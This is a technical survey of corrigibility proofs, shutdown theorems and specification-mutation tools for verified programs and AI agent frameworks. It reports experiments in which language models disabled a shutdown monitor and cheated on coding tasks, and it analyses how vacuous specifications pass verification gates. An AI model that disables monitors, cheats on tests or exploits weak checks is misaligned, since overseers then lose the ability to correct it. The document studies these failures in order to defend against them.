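### Safety goals in order of priority

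*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate scores instead of requiring a full account of human values. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off-switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The scores are weighted far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a safety violation. Nayebi proved that the best policy in a single-round game always waits for approval, rather than acting without asking or turning itself off.

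However, an agent that sends no messages gets the maximum score for truthfulness, because the score requires only that every message it sends is true. An agent can also mislead people by choosing which truths to tell. Nayebi proved that a corrigible agent may still leave the human worse off, and that the five scores prevent this if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless. So the proof of benefit assumes two of Carey and Everitt's three conditions. Nayebi calls the vigilance assumption mild, but a human may find it hard to be vigilant if the agent tells them nothing.

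The definition for games with several rounds has a similar weakness. One condition requires the game to end in shutdown if either player chooses "off". The rules of the game already ensure this, so the condition excludes no agent. Also, the human can choose "off" only after the agent has waited for approval. A separate condition that forbids interfering with the switch can rule out bad agents.

Nayebi's theorem for several rounds also depends on the discount factor γ, which sets how much a reward in the next round counts compared with the same reward now. Each of three safety margins must be larger than

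2Wγ / (1 − γ)

where W is the sum of the four safety weights plus the largest possible weighted task score. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight, and W is more than four times that weight. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is less than 1, which means that γ is below 1/9. The theorem covers only agents that care very little about the future. Nayebi suggests widening the gaps between the weights when γ is close to 1, but that also increases W, so it cannot raise this limit.

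The guarantee of benefit over several rounds is weaker still. It requires the expected task score in every safe history to be at least B, the highest task score the model allows. The agent would have to achieve the maximum every time, with no error in learning or planning. The proof is correct, but almost no agent meets its conditions.

### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts with any ordinary goal and changes how it rewards the agent. One example is a robot that has to cross a tile where it may receive a shutdown request. It can also take a detour to press a button that disables such requests. The transformation has three steps:

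1. Let the agent refuse updates, including shutdown, at no cost. It then has no reason to take the detour.
2. Reward each action according to the long-run result the agent would expect if it refused all updates, even if it actually accepts them. Give this reward immediately, and make the agent care about nothing later.
3. Add a small bonus for accepting updates.

The robot now prefers to go straight to its target and accept a shutdown request if one arrives. This method also handles the coin example. If the agent refuses updates, an arm that presses the button changes nothing, so watching and building the arm are both worth 5 points. The construction machines remain a problem for the basic version, because making them stoppable still takes effort and adds nothing to the reward. Hudson's extended version penalises building such machines, but it needs a list of the actions that create uncorrectable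 agents, and he leaves a full definition of those actions to later work.

Hudson calls a goal corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same when the goal was guaranteed to survive every authorised update. An intermediate goal in his own construction shows that this definition is too permissive. That goal, which applies before the agent has any way to refuse updates, immediately rewards each action with its long-run value under the original goal. Blocking updates therefore still earns a high reward if it was valuable under the original goal. But the agent now considers only the immediate reward, so guaranteeing that its goal will survive does not change its best actions, and the goal counts as corrigible. Hudson points out that this goal still rewards blocking, so he adds the other steps, which make the finished goal safer than the definition requires.

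Even after the last step, the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to avoid blocking updates if doing so takes no effort. Hudson therefore wants update channels that take at least a little effort to disrupt. The agent may also block updates by accident or do serious damage before anyone requests shutdown. Hudson relies on the original goal to make the agent vigilant and cautious.

Hudson also tried the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in their instructions. The models had coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating, and a monitor would shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models knew they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time with the ordinary goal and 1% of the time with the transformed one. They cheated in roughly nine out of ten cases with either goal. This was the intended result, since the transformation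 makes a bad goal correctable without improving it.

### A theorem about agents that nobody asked to stop

Elliott Thornley's version of the shutdown problem has roughly the same criteria as the 2015 version, but omits the one about building other agents. In 2024 he proved a theorem about why these criteria are difficult to meet. In the theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make it more likely. Under six assumptions, the agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and try to cause the press if it prefers what it expects to happen with one. Most of the assumptions are standard principles of rational choice, such as transitive preferences. The last is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself.

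In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad adds a human who can ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. He compares the agent to a dog that would rather eat something it has found but drops it when told to. A request could change the agent's behaviour in two ways. The agent might take the request as a warning that continuing would be catastrophic, and so come to prefer shutdown. The theorem still applies in that case, but it implies that the agent will seek shutdown. Or the agent might care about respecting the request. Tampering with the button would then matter to it, and the last assumption would fail.

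Neither possibility refutes the theorem, because one changes the agent's expectations and the other breaks one of Thornley's stated assumptions. Thorstad objects to using the theorem as evidence that agents would resist shutdown even when people had warned them of a catastrophe. Thornley had defended the assumption by arguing that it would be hard to train agents to dislike tampering with the button. Thorstad replies that agents would need this training only if they were otherwise willing to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. But Carey's agent with the sign error is a countermodel to the hope that a warning will be enough. It gives the human's instructions their proper weight as evidence and still takes the action that loses 50 points, because the error in its reward model leads it to the wrong conclusion about what they are evidence for.

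Thornley proposes training agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so that they gain nothing by staying on longer. Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues trained agents to choose at random between shorter and longer runs and to collect as many coins as possible in whichever they chose. The researchers measured each agent's usefulness by comparing its performance with the best possible in a run of the same length.

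*Revisiting the shutdown problem* gives a countermodel to this measure of usefulness. A game lasts two steps, or five if the agent presses a button, and only the longer game leaves time to collect both coins. An agent that picks a length at random and then collects as many coins as it can in that time gets a perfect score. It would still get a perfect score if the longer game offered a thousand coins, although it would miss most of them about half the time. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary meaning of usefulness, which the expected number of coins captures better. Hudson also objects that such an agent treats even a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if it were certain, so the training does not ensure corrigibility.

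## Verified programs and machine-written specifications

Most of the agents in the shutdown proofs are theoretical. But many ordinary programs have machine-checked proofs, so researchers can count how often the specifications for these programs would accept an incorrect program.

A specification for such a program usually has two parts. The precondition states what must be true of the inputs, and the postcondition states what must be true of the result. A proof must show that every input that meets the precondition leads to a result that meets the postcondition. In Dafny, the programmer writes both conditions next to the code and the built-in verifier looks for a proof. The verifier often needs hints, such as loop invariants, which are statements that stay true on each pass through a loop.

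Sorting a list shows how easily a postcondition can require too little. *IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu et al., 2024) starts with the postcondition that each number in the output is no larger than the next, which it describes as a common beginner's mistake. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this vacuously, because there are no numbers to compare. A program that returns 1, 42, 100 for every input satisfies it non-vacuously, because those numbers are in order. The missing condition is that the output contains the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times.

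| Program | Output is in order | Same numbers as the input | Output equals the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list | holds | holds | fails |
| Returns an empty list | holds | fails | fails |
| Returns the list unchanged | fails | holds | holds |

The last column shows the opposite mistake. If the postcondition requires the output to be both sorted and equal to the input, no program can satisfy it for an unsorted list. The proof then fails, and the programmer may spend days looking for a fault in a correct program.

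Unlike a stricter postcondition, a stricter precondition makes a specification easier to satisfy, because the program has fewer inputs to handle. If no input satisfies the precondition, every program passes.

### Testing a specification without a program

IronSpec is a set of three tools for Dafny specifications, two of which work before anyone has written a program. The simplest is a sanity checker of about 300 lines, which analyses the text of a specification without running the verifier. It gives its most serious warning if the postcondition doesn't refer to the input or leaves the output entirely unconstrained. It gives milder warnings if the postcondition uses only part of the input or constrains only part of the output. The faulty sorting specification gets the most serious warning because it doesn't refer to the input.

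Spec-testing proofs require a person to supply examples. For sorting, the tester might choose the input 42, 1, 500 and the output 42, 500, and try to prove with the verifier that the specification rejects this pair. If the proof fails, the specification may be wrong, or the verifier may only need more help, so the tester next tries to prove that the specification accepts the pair. If that proof succeeds, the pair is a countermodel to the claim that the specification describes sorting.

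Other spec-testing proofs check that the precondition accepts the inputs it should, or that the postcondition accepts correct results. Goldweber and colleagues wrote 70 such proofs for deliberately faulty variants of five small specifications. The proofs exposed all the errors, and only 21 proofs needed extra hints, averaging 1.7 lines each. For sorting, 21 proofs covered ten faulty specifications. No single kind of proof exposed the errors in all ten, and two proofs exposed nothing because they tested cases that every faulty version handled correctly.

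### Strengthening the specification

IronSpec's mutation tool needs a program that already verifies. It makes one small change to the specification, leaves the program unchanged and checks whether the proof still passes. If the proof passes with a stricter specification, the program does something that the original specification didn't require, and a person has to decide whether the specification should require it.

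In the sorting specification, the tool can change "no larger than the next" to "smaller than the next". A correct sorting program kills this mutant, because its output violates the stricter version whenever the list has a repeated number. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies both versions, which should make the programmer suspicious.

Most changes to a specification are uninformative, so the tool filters them in three steps:

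1. It discards any mutant that is equivalent to the original or weaker, since the program is certain to satisfy it. The verifier can check this by proving that the original implies the mutant. It has to compare whole specifications, because making the "if" part of a conditional stricter makes the conditional as a whole weaker.
2. It discards mutants that have become vacuous.
3. It runs the full proof against each remaining mutant.

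The tool then ranks the survivors by strength and shows the strongest in each group. The order of the steps saves time because one run of the full proof can take about an hour for a large system.

Goldweber and colleagues applied IronSpec to 14 specifications. They had written six themselves, two came from an earlier study of faulty specifications, and six belonged to real verified systems. They found ten bugs, at least one in each real system, and the systems' developers confirmed them.

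| Source of the first hint | Bugs | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sanity checker | 5 | A solver for logical formulas (2), an Ethereum specification (1), Amazon's encryption library (2) |
| Spec-testing proofs | 3 | QBFT, a protocol for agreeing on a blockchain |
| Mutation | 2 | A protocol for running an Ethereum validator on several machines (1), a file server (1) |

Several of these specifications would have accepted a useless program. The encryption library's top-level specification allowed a program that "encrypted" every message as a single zero byte. The file server's specification allowed a program that returned an error for every write request, much as the first shutdown formula allowed an agent that was always off. The actual programs behaved properly in these cases, but a later edit could have broken them without invalidating the proof.

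The QBFT bugs were harder to see because they hid one another. QBFT has to work even if some participants are malicious, so its specification models what an adversary can do. One bug restricted the adversary too much, by letting it copy signatures from only some types of message. Another let it send signatures that honest participants had never given, which the protocol assumes is impossible. When the researchers corrected only the first bug, the safety proof failed, and they could construct an attack. The third bug, a loose specification for creating new blocks, let even honest participants send signatures that nobody had given.

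Across all 14 specifications, 61 mutants survived, and Goldweber and colleagues judged 13 of them to be false alarms. Eleven of the 13 further restricted the QBFT adversary. A protocol that withstands a strong adversary also withstands a weaker one, so these mutants were bound to survive, and giving the adversary more freedom would have been a better test. But some of them implied that the proof would pass with no adversary at all, which led the researchers to ask how much the adversary could do, and so to find the QBFT bugs.

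### Changing the program

Mutating the program instead is an older idea. In *Mutation Analysis for Coq*, Celik, Palmskog and colleagues changed definitions in projects written for the proof assistant Coq and rechecked the proofs that depended on them. For example, one function sets a single table entry to a new value. Swapping its two branches produces a mutant that overwrites every entry except that one.

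One of the function's two theorems is that setting an entry to the value it already has leaves that entry unchanged. The mutant satisfies this theorem because it never modifies that entry. The other theorem, that all other entries stay the same, kills the mutant. A project that proved only the first theorem would have established almost nothing about the function.

Celik and colleagues warn that a failed proof does not always mean a fault has been detected. Coq proofs are often brittle and can fail after a harmless change, so a mutation score may make a specification look stronger than it is.

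MutDafny, the tool that exposed the program returning an empty list of common elements, applies the same idea to Dafny on a larger scale. Amaral and colleagues gave it 40 kinds of change, taking 30 from mutation tools for other languages and deriving ten from corrections that programmers had made to real Dafny code. The new kinds include swapping two neighbouring statements and using the wrong variable of the right type. Specifications failed to rule out a larger share of the new mutants than of the traditional ones.

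The tool produced 118,458 mutants of 794 programs, and 30,459 survived. On average, a program's specification killed 82% of its mutants, excluding those that did not compile or timed out. Of the survivors, 11,035 were in parts of programs that had a postcondition. Amaral and colleagues picked 24 files at random and read all 284 of these survivors in them.

| Result of reading the mutant | Mutants |
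|---|---|
| Revealed a weak specification | 77 |
| Equivalent to the original program | 157 |
| Undecided | 50 |

The 77 useful mutants pointed to only five weak specifications. One was for a program that inserts a number into a search tree. The specification required the result to be a properly ordered tree but not to contain the new number, so a program that returned the old tree unchanged would pass. The other four specifications were for programs written by language models. Other researchers had already found three of the five weaknesses, which suggests that the method finds real ones.

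One person took eight hours to read the 284 mutants. At that rate, reading all 11,035 would take about 310 hours, and more than half of that time would be spent on equivalent mutants. Amaral and colleagues therefore expect programmers to use the tool on one new component at a time.

### What each kind of mutation reveals

Goldweber and colleagues mutate the specification partly to avoid this work. A specification is shorter than a program, so it has fewer mutants. A verifier can also often determine which of two specifications is stricter, whereas no general method can determine whether two programs behave the same.

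But the sorting example shows what mutating the specification can miss. When the researchers combined the faulty sorting specification with a correct program, IronSpec produced 50 mutants and none survived. They attribute this to extra loop invariants in the program, which made the proofs fail. The tool also alters only existing conditions, so no mutant could have added the missing requirement that the output keep the same numbers. Mutating the program exposes the omission, since a mutant that returns an empty list still verifies. Such a mutant is also easier to judge because anyone can run it, while a surviving specification only indicates where to look for a bad program.

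Mutating the specification is possible even when there is no program to mutate. QBFT's adversary and network exist only as descriptions, and so did the function that created new blocks. Three surviving mutants of the network description involved variables that nothing else in the specification used.

Both methods are limited because they start from an existing program. If the program and its specification leave out the same requirement, one small change to either is unlikely to add it. IronSpec may find nothing if a faulty program does only what its faulty specification requires.

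Specifications for model checking have similar gaps. Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking*, mutated a model of a mine's water pump and a model of control software used at CERN. The pump's 12 properties together killed about 61% of 88 mutants, and the CERN software's 17 properties killed about 40% of 406. Two of the pump's properties killed none. Some of the surviving mutants may have been impossible to kill because they only removed runs from the model (Cordy and colleagues call these "subsumed").

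### Rewarding a language model for specifications

Language models now write both programs and specifications, and researchers train them on a verifier's results. A model rewarded whenever a check passes can learn to write specifications that don't constrain the program.

In *TLA-Prover*, Spencer, Bisharat and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 20 billion parameters to write specifications in TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems. Its output contains a formal model of a system and an invariant, a property that should hold in every state the system can reach. The model checker TLC then tests the invariant. Because the language model chooses the invariant, it could pass this test every time by writing "TRUE".

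The researchers grade each output at one of four levels:

- Bronze: the output is not valid TLA+.
- Silver: it is valid, but TLC does not accept it.
- Gold: TLC explores every reachable state and the invariant always holds.
- Diamond: the output is Gold, and TLC also finds a violation after a small change to the invariant.

Suppose a counter cycles through 0, 1 and 2, and the invariant requires it to stay between 0 and 2. Changing the lower limit to 1 produces a violation when the counter is 0, so the output reaches Diamond. The invariant "TRUE" contains no limit to change. In the main stage of training, the model repaired faulty specifications, and moving from Gold to Diamond earned the largest part of the reward.

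The trained model reached Diamond on 9 of 30 new problems, or 30%. Spencer and colleagues compare this with 8.6%, the average rate at which 25 untrained models passed TLC in an earlier study. That study used different problems, and with only 30 problems in the new test, each one changes the result by 3.3 percentage points. The same model before training is a closer comparison, and it solved none of the 30.

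All nine solutions that reached Gold also reached Diamond, which Spencer and colleagues take as strong evidence that the model did not learn to write always-true invariants. The test caught one invariant equivalent to "TRUE" from a variant of the model trained by another method.

However, a useless invariant can pass this test. The test picks one of three kinds of change at random, and one kind negates part of the invariant. If TLC has accepted an invariant, every part of it is true in every reachable state, so negating any part produces a violation, whether or not that part is useful. Another kind reverses a comparison, which turns the always-true invariant "n = n" into "n ≠ n", and TLC rejects that. Narrowing the invariant slightly, as in the counter example, is a better test because an always-true invariant can still hold after the change.

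Spencer and colleagues also acknowledge that nontrivial invariants can pass the mutation test while missing the interesting behaviour. Most of the successful outputs follow one template, in which the invariant requires only that variables stay within their permitted values. For a system that lets one process at a time use a printer, such an invariant could require each process to be either waiting or printing. It would pass the test without ruling out two processes printing at once. The model solved none of the problems about communication, concurrency or transactions, and the researchers recommend that a person review every specification it writes.

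### Two models reading one text

Another way to check a machine-written specification is to have two models formalize the same text separately and compare the results. Maji (2026), in *When Verification Is Not Agreement*, does this with the numerical entry criteria for clinical trials, such as a minimum age. One model, the specifier, writes a formal condition for eligibility. Another, the implementer, writes a program that decides eligibility. Dafny then checks whether the program and the condition always give the same answer.

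In the original design, both models received the same list of facts, already extracted from the text. Dafny verified 50 of 52 documents on the first attempt, and a mutation check caught every deliberate change to the conditions. But these results did not test whether the list was correct, because the models could not interpret the text differently.

Maji then had each model read the original text. The implementer received the names and types of the specifier's variables but not the specifier's limits. Even with GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the results agreed on only 59.3% of the 91 documents that allowed a comparison. Agreement fell from 78.6% for documents with one to three conditions to 15.4% for those with eight or more. From one document, the models extracted opposite age limits, "at least 18" and "under 18".

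The two copies of the model agreed on 54 conditions, and all 54 passed the mutation check. Passing does not show that a condition matches the text, since "under 18" is as sensitive to small changes as its opposite, "at least 18". Agreement is better evidence, but two copies of one model may well misread a sentence in the same way, and the study had no human answers to compare with.

Other pairs of models agreed less. Agreement was 53.0% with the weaker GPT-4.1-nano as the specifier and GPT-4.1-mini as the implementer, and 14.3% with the roles reversed. The two roles also had different instructions, one to read literally and the other to infer what the trial's designers meant, so ability alone may not explain the difference.

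Two of the apparent agreements in these pairs were worthless. The mutation check flagged a condition that no patient could satisfy, and the implementer's program had matched it. A separate check of the code found a program that only called the specifier's condition and returned the result, so the comparison could not fail whatever the condition was.

### Expected values that move with the fault

*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports a less obvious form of the same fault in a test for an air traffic control simulator. The test checked holding patterns, the oval loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land. The width of the loop should be twice the aircraft's turning radius, and the test allowed a difference of 6%. To get the expected width, the test called the simulator's own function for the turning radius with the simulated aircraft's actual speed.

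One mutant lowers that speed from 230 to 200 knots. The turning radius depends on the square of the speed, so the loop becomes about 24% too narrow. The expected width shrinks by the same proportion, and the test passes. In general, if a fault multiplies both the measured value m and the expected value e by k, then

km / ke = m / e

The comparison gives the same result as before, so trying more inputs cannot expose the fault.

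According to Canedo, this test is non-vacuous under every definition of vacuity found in a literature search. Changing either width alone makes the comparison fail, so both seem to matter. A real fault changes them together, but the simulator's code links them, and a check of the formula does not cover that code. A shutdown test would have the same weakness if it required the agent to be off whenever the agent's own log recorded a press. A fault that stopped the agent from noticing presses would also keep them out of the log, so the test would still pass.

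Mutating the code reveals when a test takes its expected values from the code it checks, because more mutants survive. Canedo's original tests killed 12 of 46 mutants of the code for holding patterns. They killed 21 after Canedo rewrote them to calculate the expected values from published aviation rules, without adding any assertions. In a reverse experiment, Canedo changed a sound test of another component to read its expected value from the code under test, and the number of mutants it killed fell from 18 to 14 out of 19.

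The count of nine additional mutants overstates the improvement, because eight of them failed exactly the same three tests and so amount to one symptom. The simulator's ordinary hand-written tests also already caught all but one of the nine. Canedo examined 12 groups of tests and found six cases in which a value came from the code under test, but only two of these cases hid more than one mutant. All the evidence comes from one system, and the same person wrote the simulator and the tests, with help from AI models.

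Canedo also found a real defect by writing a test that the simulator had lacked. When two aircraft come too close, the collision-avoidance system should tell one to climb and the other to descend. The test failed because a later step in the code changed the instruction to "climb" for any aircraft on final approach, so two aircraft on approach would both climb. The simulator had logged opposite instructions in all 147 recorded cases because it logged them before that step.

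## A verified framework for AI agents and its three checks

An AI agent needs ordinary software to carry out what the AI decides. The Pocket Flow documentation describes a 100-line framework that does this, in which an agent is a graph. Each node does a simple task, and labelled arrows lead from one node to the next.

In 2026, Moon and Varshney proved in Dafny that PocketFlow keeps an agent within a fixed policy whatever the AI chooses to do. Language models wrote the specification and the proof from a template, so the researchers added safeguards against specifications that pass trivially. When they switched off one safeguard, a faulty specification passed the three remaining checks.

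### An AI that may do anything

The proof assumes almost nothing about the AI. At each step, the AI may return any value of a fixed action type with four kinds of action, and the proof must cover every possible sequence of these values. Moon and Varshney call such an AI a havoc oracle, after the verifiers' term for a value that could be anything. The result therefore holds whether the model is helpful or hostile.

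The framework responds to each action by emitting an event. If it rejects the action, the event has no effect. The policy has three parts:

- The framework reads a file only if the file's path lies inside the agent's workspace folder.
- It calls a tool only if the tool is on a list of allowed tools.
- It takes another step only if the agent has not reached its step limit.

The model records past reads and tool calls in two lists and counts the steps. Since only permitted events enter the record, the theorem also implies that every recorded read is inside the workspace and every recorded tool call is on the allowed list.

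Allowing the AI to take any action rules out one kind of trivial pass. The delivery robot at the door met its specification by making an assumption about its environment false, but here there is no assumption about the AI's choices to make false. The theorem also requires the model to have a response to every action, so the model can't satisfy the policy by getting stuck.

However, all three parts of the policy are prohibitions, so a framework that rejected every action would satisfy them, just as the idle agent satisfied the first shutdown formula. Moon and Varshney also ran the compiled program on mixtures of permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events. A program that recorded nothing would meet that condition too, so such a test should also confirm that permitted actions get through.

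### Matching two models

The proof uses two models of the framework. The abstract model describes the permitted events and their effects in simple terms, while the concrete model follows the framework's main loop. Moon and Varshney prove that the abstract model obeys the policy and that the concrete model refines the abstract one, meaning the abstract model can match everything the concrete model does.

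Write m for a state of the abstract model and c for a state of the concrete one. R(m, c) means that the two states correspond, and Q(d, e) means that abstract event d corresponds to concrete event e. Refinement has three conditions:

1. The starting states correspond: R(m₀, c₀).
2. Suppose R(m, c) holds and action a takes the concrete model from c to c′ with event e. Then the same action can take the abstract model from m to some state m′ with some event d, such that R(m′, c′) and Q(d, e).
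3. If the abstract step obeys the abstract policy, the matching concrete step obeys the concrete policy: Π_M(m, a, d, m′) → Π_C(c, a, e, c′).

The theorem follows by induction. The first condition gives a matching pair of states at the start, and the second extends the match one step at a time, using the same actions. Every run of the concrete model therefore has a matching abstract run. The abstract run obeys its policy at every step, so by the third condition the concrete run does too.

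To apply this result to the running program, Moon and Varshney assume that every external effect the agent can cause passes through the modelled interface. They also trust the policy and the rules for translating between the two models.

### Hiding the code from the model that writes the property

A language model with access to a program's code may write a specification that only describes what the code does. If the code recorded every path it received, the model might write the specification "the framework records every path it receives". The proof would pass, but the specification would permit reads from anywhere.

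Moon and Varshney address this problem with an information barrier. The step that writes the safety property receives a description of the interface and the template, but not the code. A later step receives the code and writes the concrete model, but it can't weaken the property. *ATLAS* (2025), a pipeline for producing verified Dafny programs, similarly freezes each program's specification before a model writes the program, so the model can't loosen the specification afterwards.

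In symbols, the barrier guarantees

MI(P; I | R, θ) = 0

Here P is the property, I is the implementation, R is the interface description together with the template, and θ is the language model's weights. MI is mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about one thing from another. The equation means that someone who already knows R and θ can learn nothing more about the property from the implementation.

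The barrier stops the model from copying the code in front of it, but the property may still reflect the code indirectly. R and θ can carry information about the code, because language models explored it to write the interface description. The model may also have seen PocketFlow in training, because it has been public since 2024.

Better evidence that barriers help comes from a different task. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) have one language model translate a formal specification back into English without seeing the original requirement, and another compare the translation with the requirement. They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications that they had already labelled as matching or not. The score was the average of the rates of accepting faithful specifications and rejecting faulty ones. Letting the translator see the requirement lowered the score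 in all four formal languages, but only by 0.8 to 3.0 percentage points. All 182 faulty Dafny examples in the benchmark passed Dafny's verification.

### The gates

After the models write a specification and proof, the pipeline applies three checks, which Moon and Varshney call gates. The second adapts vacuity detection from model checking, and the third follows IronSpec's use of mutation.

1. Resolution: Dafny must be able to parse and typecheck the text within 30 seconds.
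2. Vacuity: the pipeline guts the proof, and verification must then fail. It removes nearly all the facts that the proof carries from one step to the next, and empties the lemmas, the smaller results that the proof relies on.
3. Discrimination: a language model plants a plausible modelling error in the proof file, and verification must fail again.

The last two gates change only the proof file, leaving the main theorem and the trusted definitions unchanged. If a gate rejects the result, a model may revise the proof file and try again, up to a limit.

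Passing the vacuity gate is weaker evidence than the gate's name suggests. Dafny may reject a gutted proof only because the hints are missing, even if the specification requires very little. Celik and colleagues gave a similar warning about brittle proofs in Coq.

Both mutation gates also treat the proof as a whole, so a failure in any part of it satisfies them. *HoldSpec* (2026), a formal model of the temporary holds that businesses place on customers' payment cards, shows how this can mislead. Its test breaks the specification ten times, aiming each change at a different property. With every property switched on, the model checker stops at the first failure, and for at least four of the changes that failure is in a property other than the intended one. *HoldSpec* therefore repeats each test with only the intended property switched on. All ten changes still cause a failure, so each property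 can catch its intended change without the others.

### Four runs and an unwritten field

Moon and Varshney ran the pipeline on each of two agents, once with the barrier and once without it. One agent reads files and uses the four actions directly. The other retrieves documents to help answer questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 did the writing and reasoning. Every path through both agents' graphs passed all three gates and the final proof. Verification took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. The runs without the barrier used 25–56% more tokens because the model that wrote the property also had to read the code.

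For the file-reading agent, the barrier made little difference. Without it, the specification contained an extra condition about the agent's history, a particular starting node, and comments that cited lines of code. The barrier was meant to prevent tautological specifications, but this one was not tautological even without it.

The document agent caused more trouble because it did not fit the template. It keeps lists of the documents it has read and the documents it may read. The template had no fields for either list, but it had lists of tool calls and allowed tools.

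For the barrier, the model used the tool lists to represent document access. In its specification, reading a document adds an entry to the list of tool calls, and that entry must be on the list of allowed tools. The safety condition therefore restricts which documents the agent reads, although the specification lists them as tools.

Without the barrier, the model's input showed that documents had their own list, so its specification left the list of tool calls unchanged at every step. Because that list starts empty, it stays empty, and the condition "Every recorded tool call is on the allowed list" is vacuously true. No other condition restricts the documents. This specification also passed all three gates.

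The model that saw the code described the agent accurately, noting in its comments that this agent has no step that checks tools against a list. The underlying fault is in the template, which had nowhere to state which documents the agent may read. Renaming works around this for one kind of document list, but a reader who takes "tool calls" literally will misunderstand the theorem, and an agent that both called tools and read documents would need another pair of lists.

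### A list of reads that stays empty

A smaller example shows why the gates missed this. Suppose an agent may fetch files only from the folder /work. The policy requires every path in a list called "reads" to be inside that folder, and the list starts empty. Here are two models of the framework:

- The recording model checks each requested path. If the path is inside /work, the model fetches the file and adds the path to "reads". Otherwise it does nothing.
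- The silent model fetches any file requested and adds its path to a different list, called "fetched". It never changes "reads".

If the AI requests /home/diary.txt, the recording model refuses and the silent model fetches the file. Both satisfy the policy, because neither model's "reads" contains a path outside /work.

Suppose the proof must also show that the framework's history has one entry for every step taken. Proving this after the next step requires assuming that it was true before that step. The vacuity gate deletes this assumption, so the proof fails. For the discrimination gate, suppose the planted error makes the translation between the two models give a step count that is one too high. The abstract model starts at step 0, but the translation now gives 1, so the starting states don't match and the proof fails.

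| Claim to verify | Recording model | Silent model |
|---|---|---|
| Every path in "reads" is inside /work | holds | holds |
| Full theorem, with the fact about the history deleted | proof fails | proof fails |
| Full theorem, with the step count off by one | proof fails | proof fails |
| "reads" is always empty | fails | holds |

The two middle rows are the gates, and both models pass them. Neither mutation changes the rule that decides what goes into "reads", because that rule is outside the proof file. In every mutant of the silent model, "reads" therefore stays empty and the condition on it stays true. When verification fails, the cause is always something else, such as the history or the step count. Planting more errors in the proof file would not make the condition on "reads" fail.

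Mutating the rule itself might help, but only with the right mutation. In the recording model, the policy kills a mutant that deletes the path check. The silent model has no path check to delete, which should alert anyone who tries to target each condition with a mutant, as *HoldSpec* does. But in both models the policy would kill a mutant that adds a forbidden path to "reads", which would make the condition look effective in the silent model.

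Dafny's built-in warnings would not reliably help either. Dafny's *proof dependencies* (2023) describes an option that warns when a proof succeeds without using the statement it is supposed to prove, which indicates contradictory assumptions. But the silent model's assumptions are consistent. The model has many runs, and "reads" is empty in all of them.

Translating the specification back into English, as Amster and colleagues do, would expose the fault only if the translator were also given the rule. The condition alone translates correctly as "every recorded read is inside the workspace", which is what the designer asked for.

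### Checking that each list can fill up

The last row of the table, which replaces "is inside /work" with "false", does distinguish the two models. No path satisfies "false", so the altered condition holds only if the list is always empty. The recording model fails it as soon as the AI requests a file in /work, and the silent model passes.

Moon and Varshney propose a check of this kind, which they call template fitness. Before the final proof, the pipeline would confirm that the list each safety condition refers to can become non-empty. For the recording model, a witness is a one-step run in which the AI requests /work/notes.txt and the framework adds that path to "reads". The silent model has no such run, so the check would reject its specification. It would also reject the document agent's specification because of its empty list of tool calls.

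Tools for ordinary code already include a similar check. Kani (2023), a verifier for the programming language Rust, has a command called "cover" that checks whether a condition can be true at a given point in a program. If it can, Kani can turn the result into a test that reaches that point. In an example from Kani's documentation, the command checks whether a set can have only one element after two numbers are put into it, which is possible if the numbers are the same.

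Building the witness explicitly is safer in Dafny, because failing to prove that the list is always empty doesn't show that it can contain an entry.

The check could raise false alarms, because some lists should be empty. In the faulty specification for the document agent, for example, the list of file reads was also always empty, which is correct because that agent has no step that reads files. Someone has to decide which empty lists are harmless. Moon and Varshney suggest generating a separate template for each agent from its interface description, still behind the barrier, so that the template contains the fields the agent needs. This would avoid many such alarms, but a generated template could also leave something out.

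Even if a list can gain entries, the condition on it may be useless. If the workspace is the entire disk, for example, every path is inside it, and a single read passes the check. To catch this, the designer also needs an example of a request that the framework refuses. The step limit has no list, so the designer would instead look for a run that reaches the limit.

### The evidence from four runs

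The theorem about PocketFlow covers every sequence of actions for the agents that Moon and Varshney modelled, under their assumptions, so it doesn't depend on the number of runs. The small sample does matter for their claims about the pipeline, because those concern how well language models write specifications and how well the gates catch bad ones.

The runs' one clear result about the gates is that a specification with a vacuous safety condition passed all three. Moon and Varshney do not report a case in which a gate stopped a bad specification, so the runs can't be used to estimate how often that happens. They describe the gates as necessary but not sufficient. A better test would run the gates on many specifications with known faults, and on harmless rewrites of good ones to measure false alarms. Amster and colleagues built their benchmark this way. Of their 1,854 faithful examples, 1,029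 are rewrites that keep the original meaning, so a checker can't score well just by detecting edits.

There is even less evidence for the barrier. It made an important difference for only one agent, and the comparison used one run with the barrier and one without. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so another pair of runs might have turned out differently. Maji checked for this in the clinical-trial study by running each pairing of models three times, and the average agreement rates stayed within two percentage points of the main results. Moon and Varshney report no such repetition. They built the barrier to prevent tautologies, but here it helped by preventing the model from noticing that the template didn't fit.

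The four-action interface makes the proof manageable, and Moon and Varshney name larger frameworks such as LangChain as the next test. With dozens of actions, the proof would need more cases. The template would probably also need more fields, and a model could leave any of them unwritten. Designers could avoid the extra cases by offering one general action, such as running any command, but a policy that permits that action would barely limit what the agent may do with it.

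## Mutating agent programs and workflows

Developers who cannot prove anything about an agent can still test it, and mutation can show what their tests would miss. Here, the mutants are changed versions of the agent's description, such as its rules, instructions or permissions.

### Mutants of rule-based agents

GOAL is a programming language for agents with explicit beliefs and goals. Its programs consist mainly of rules. For example, under one rule, if a block-stacking agent believes it is holding a block and has no goal about where any block should go, it adopts the goal of putting that block on the table.

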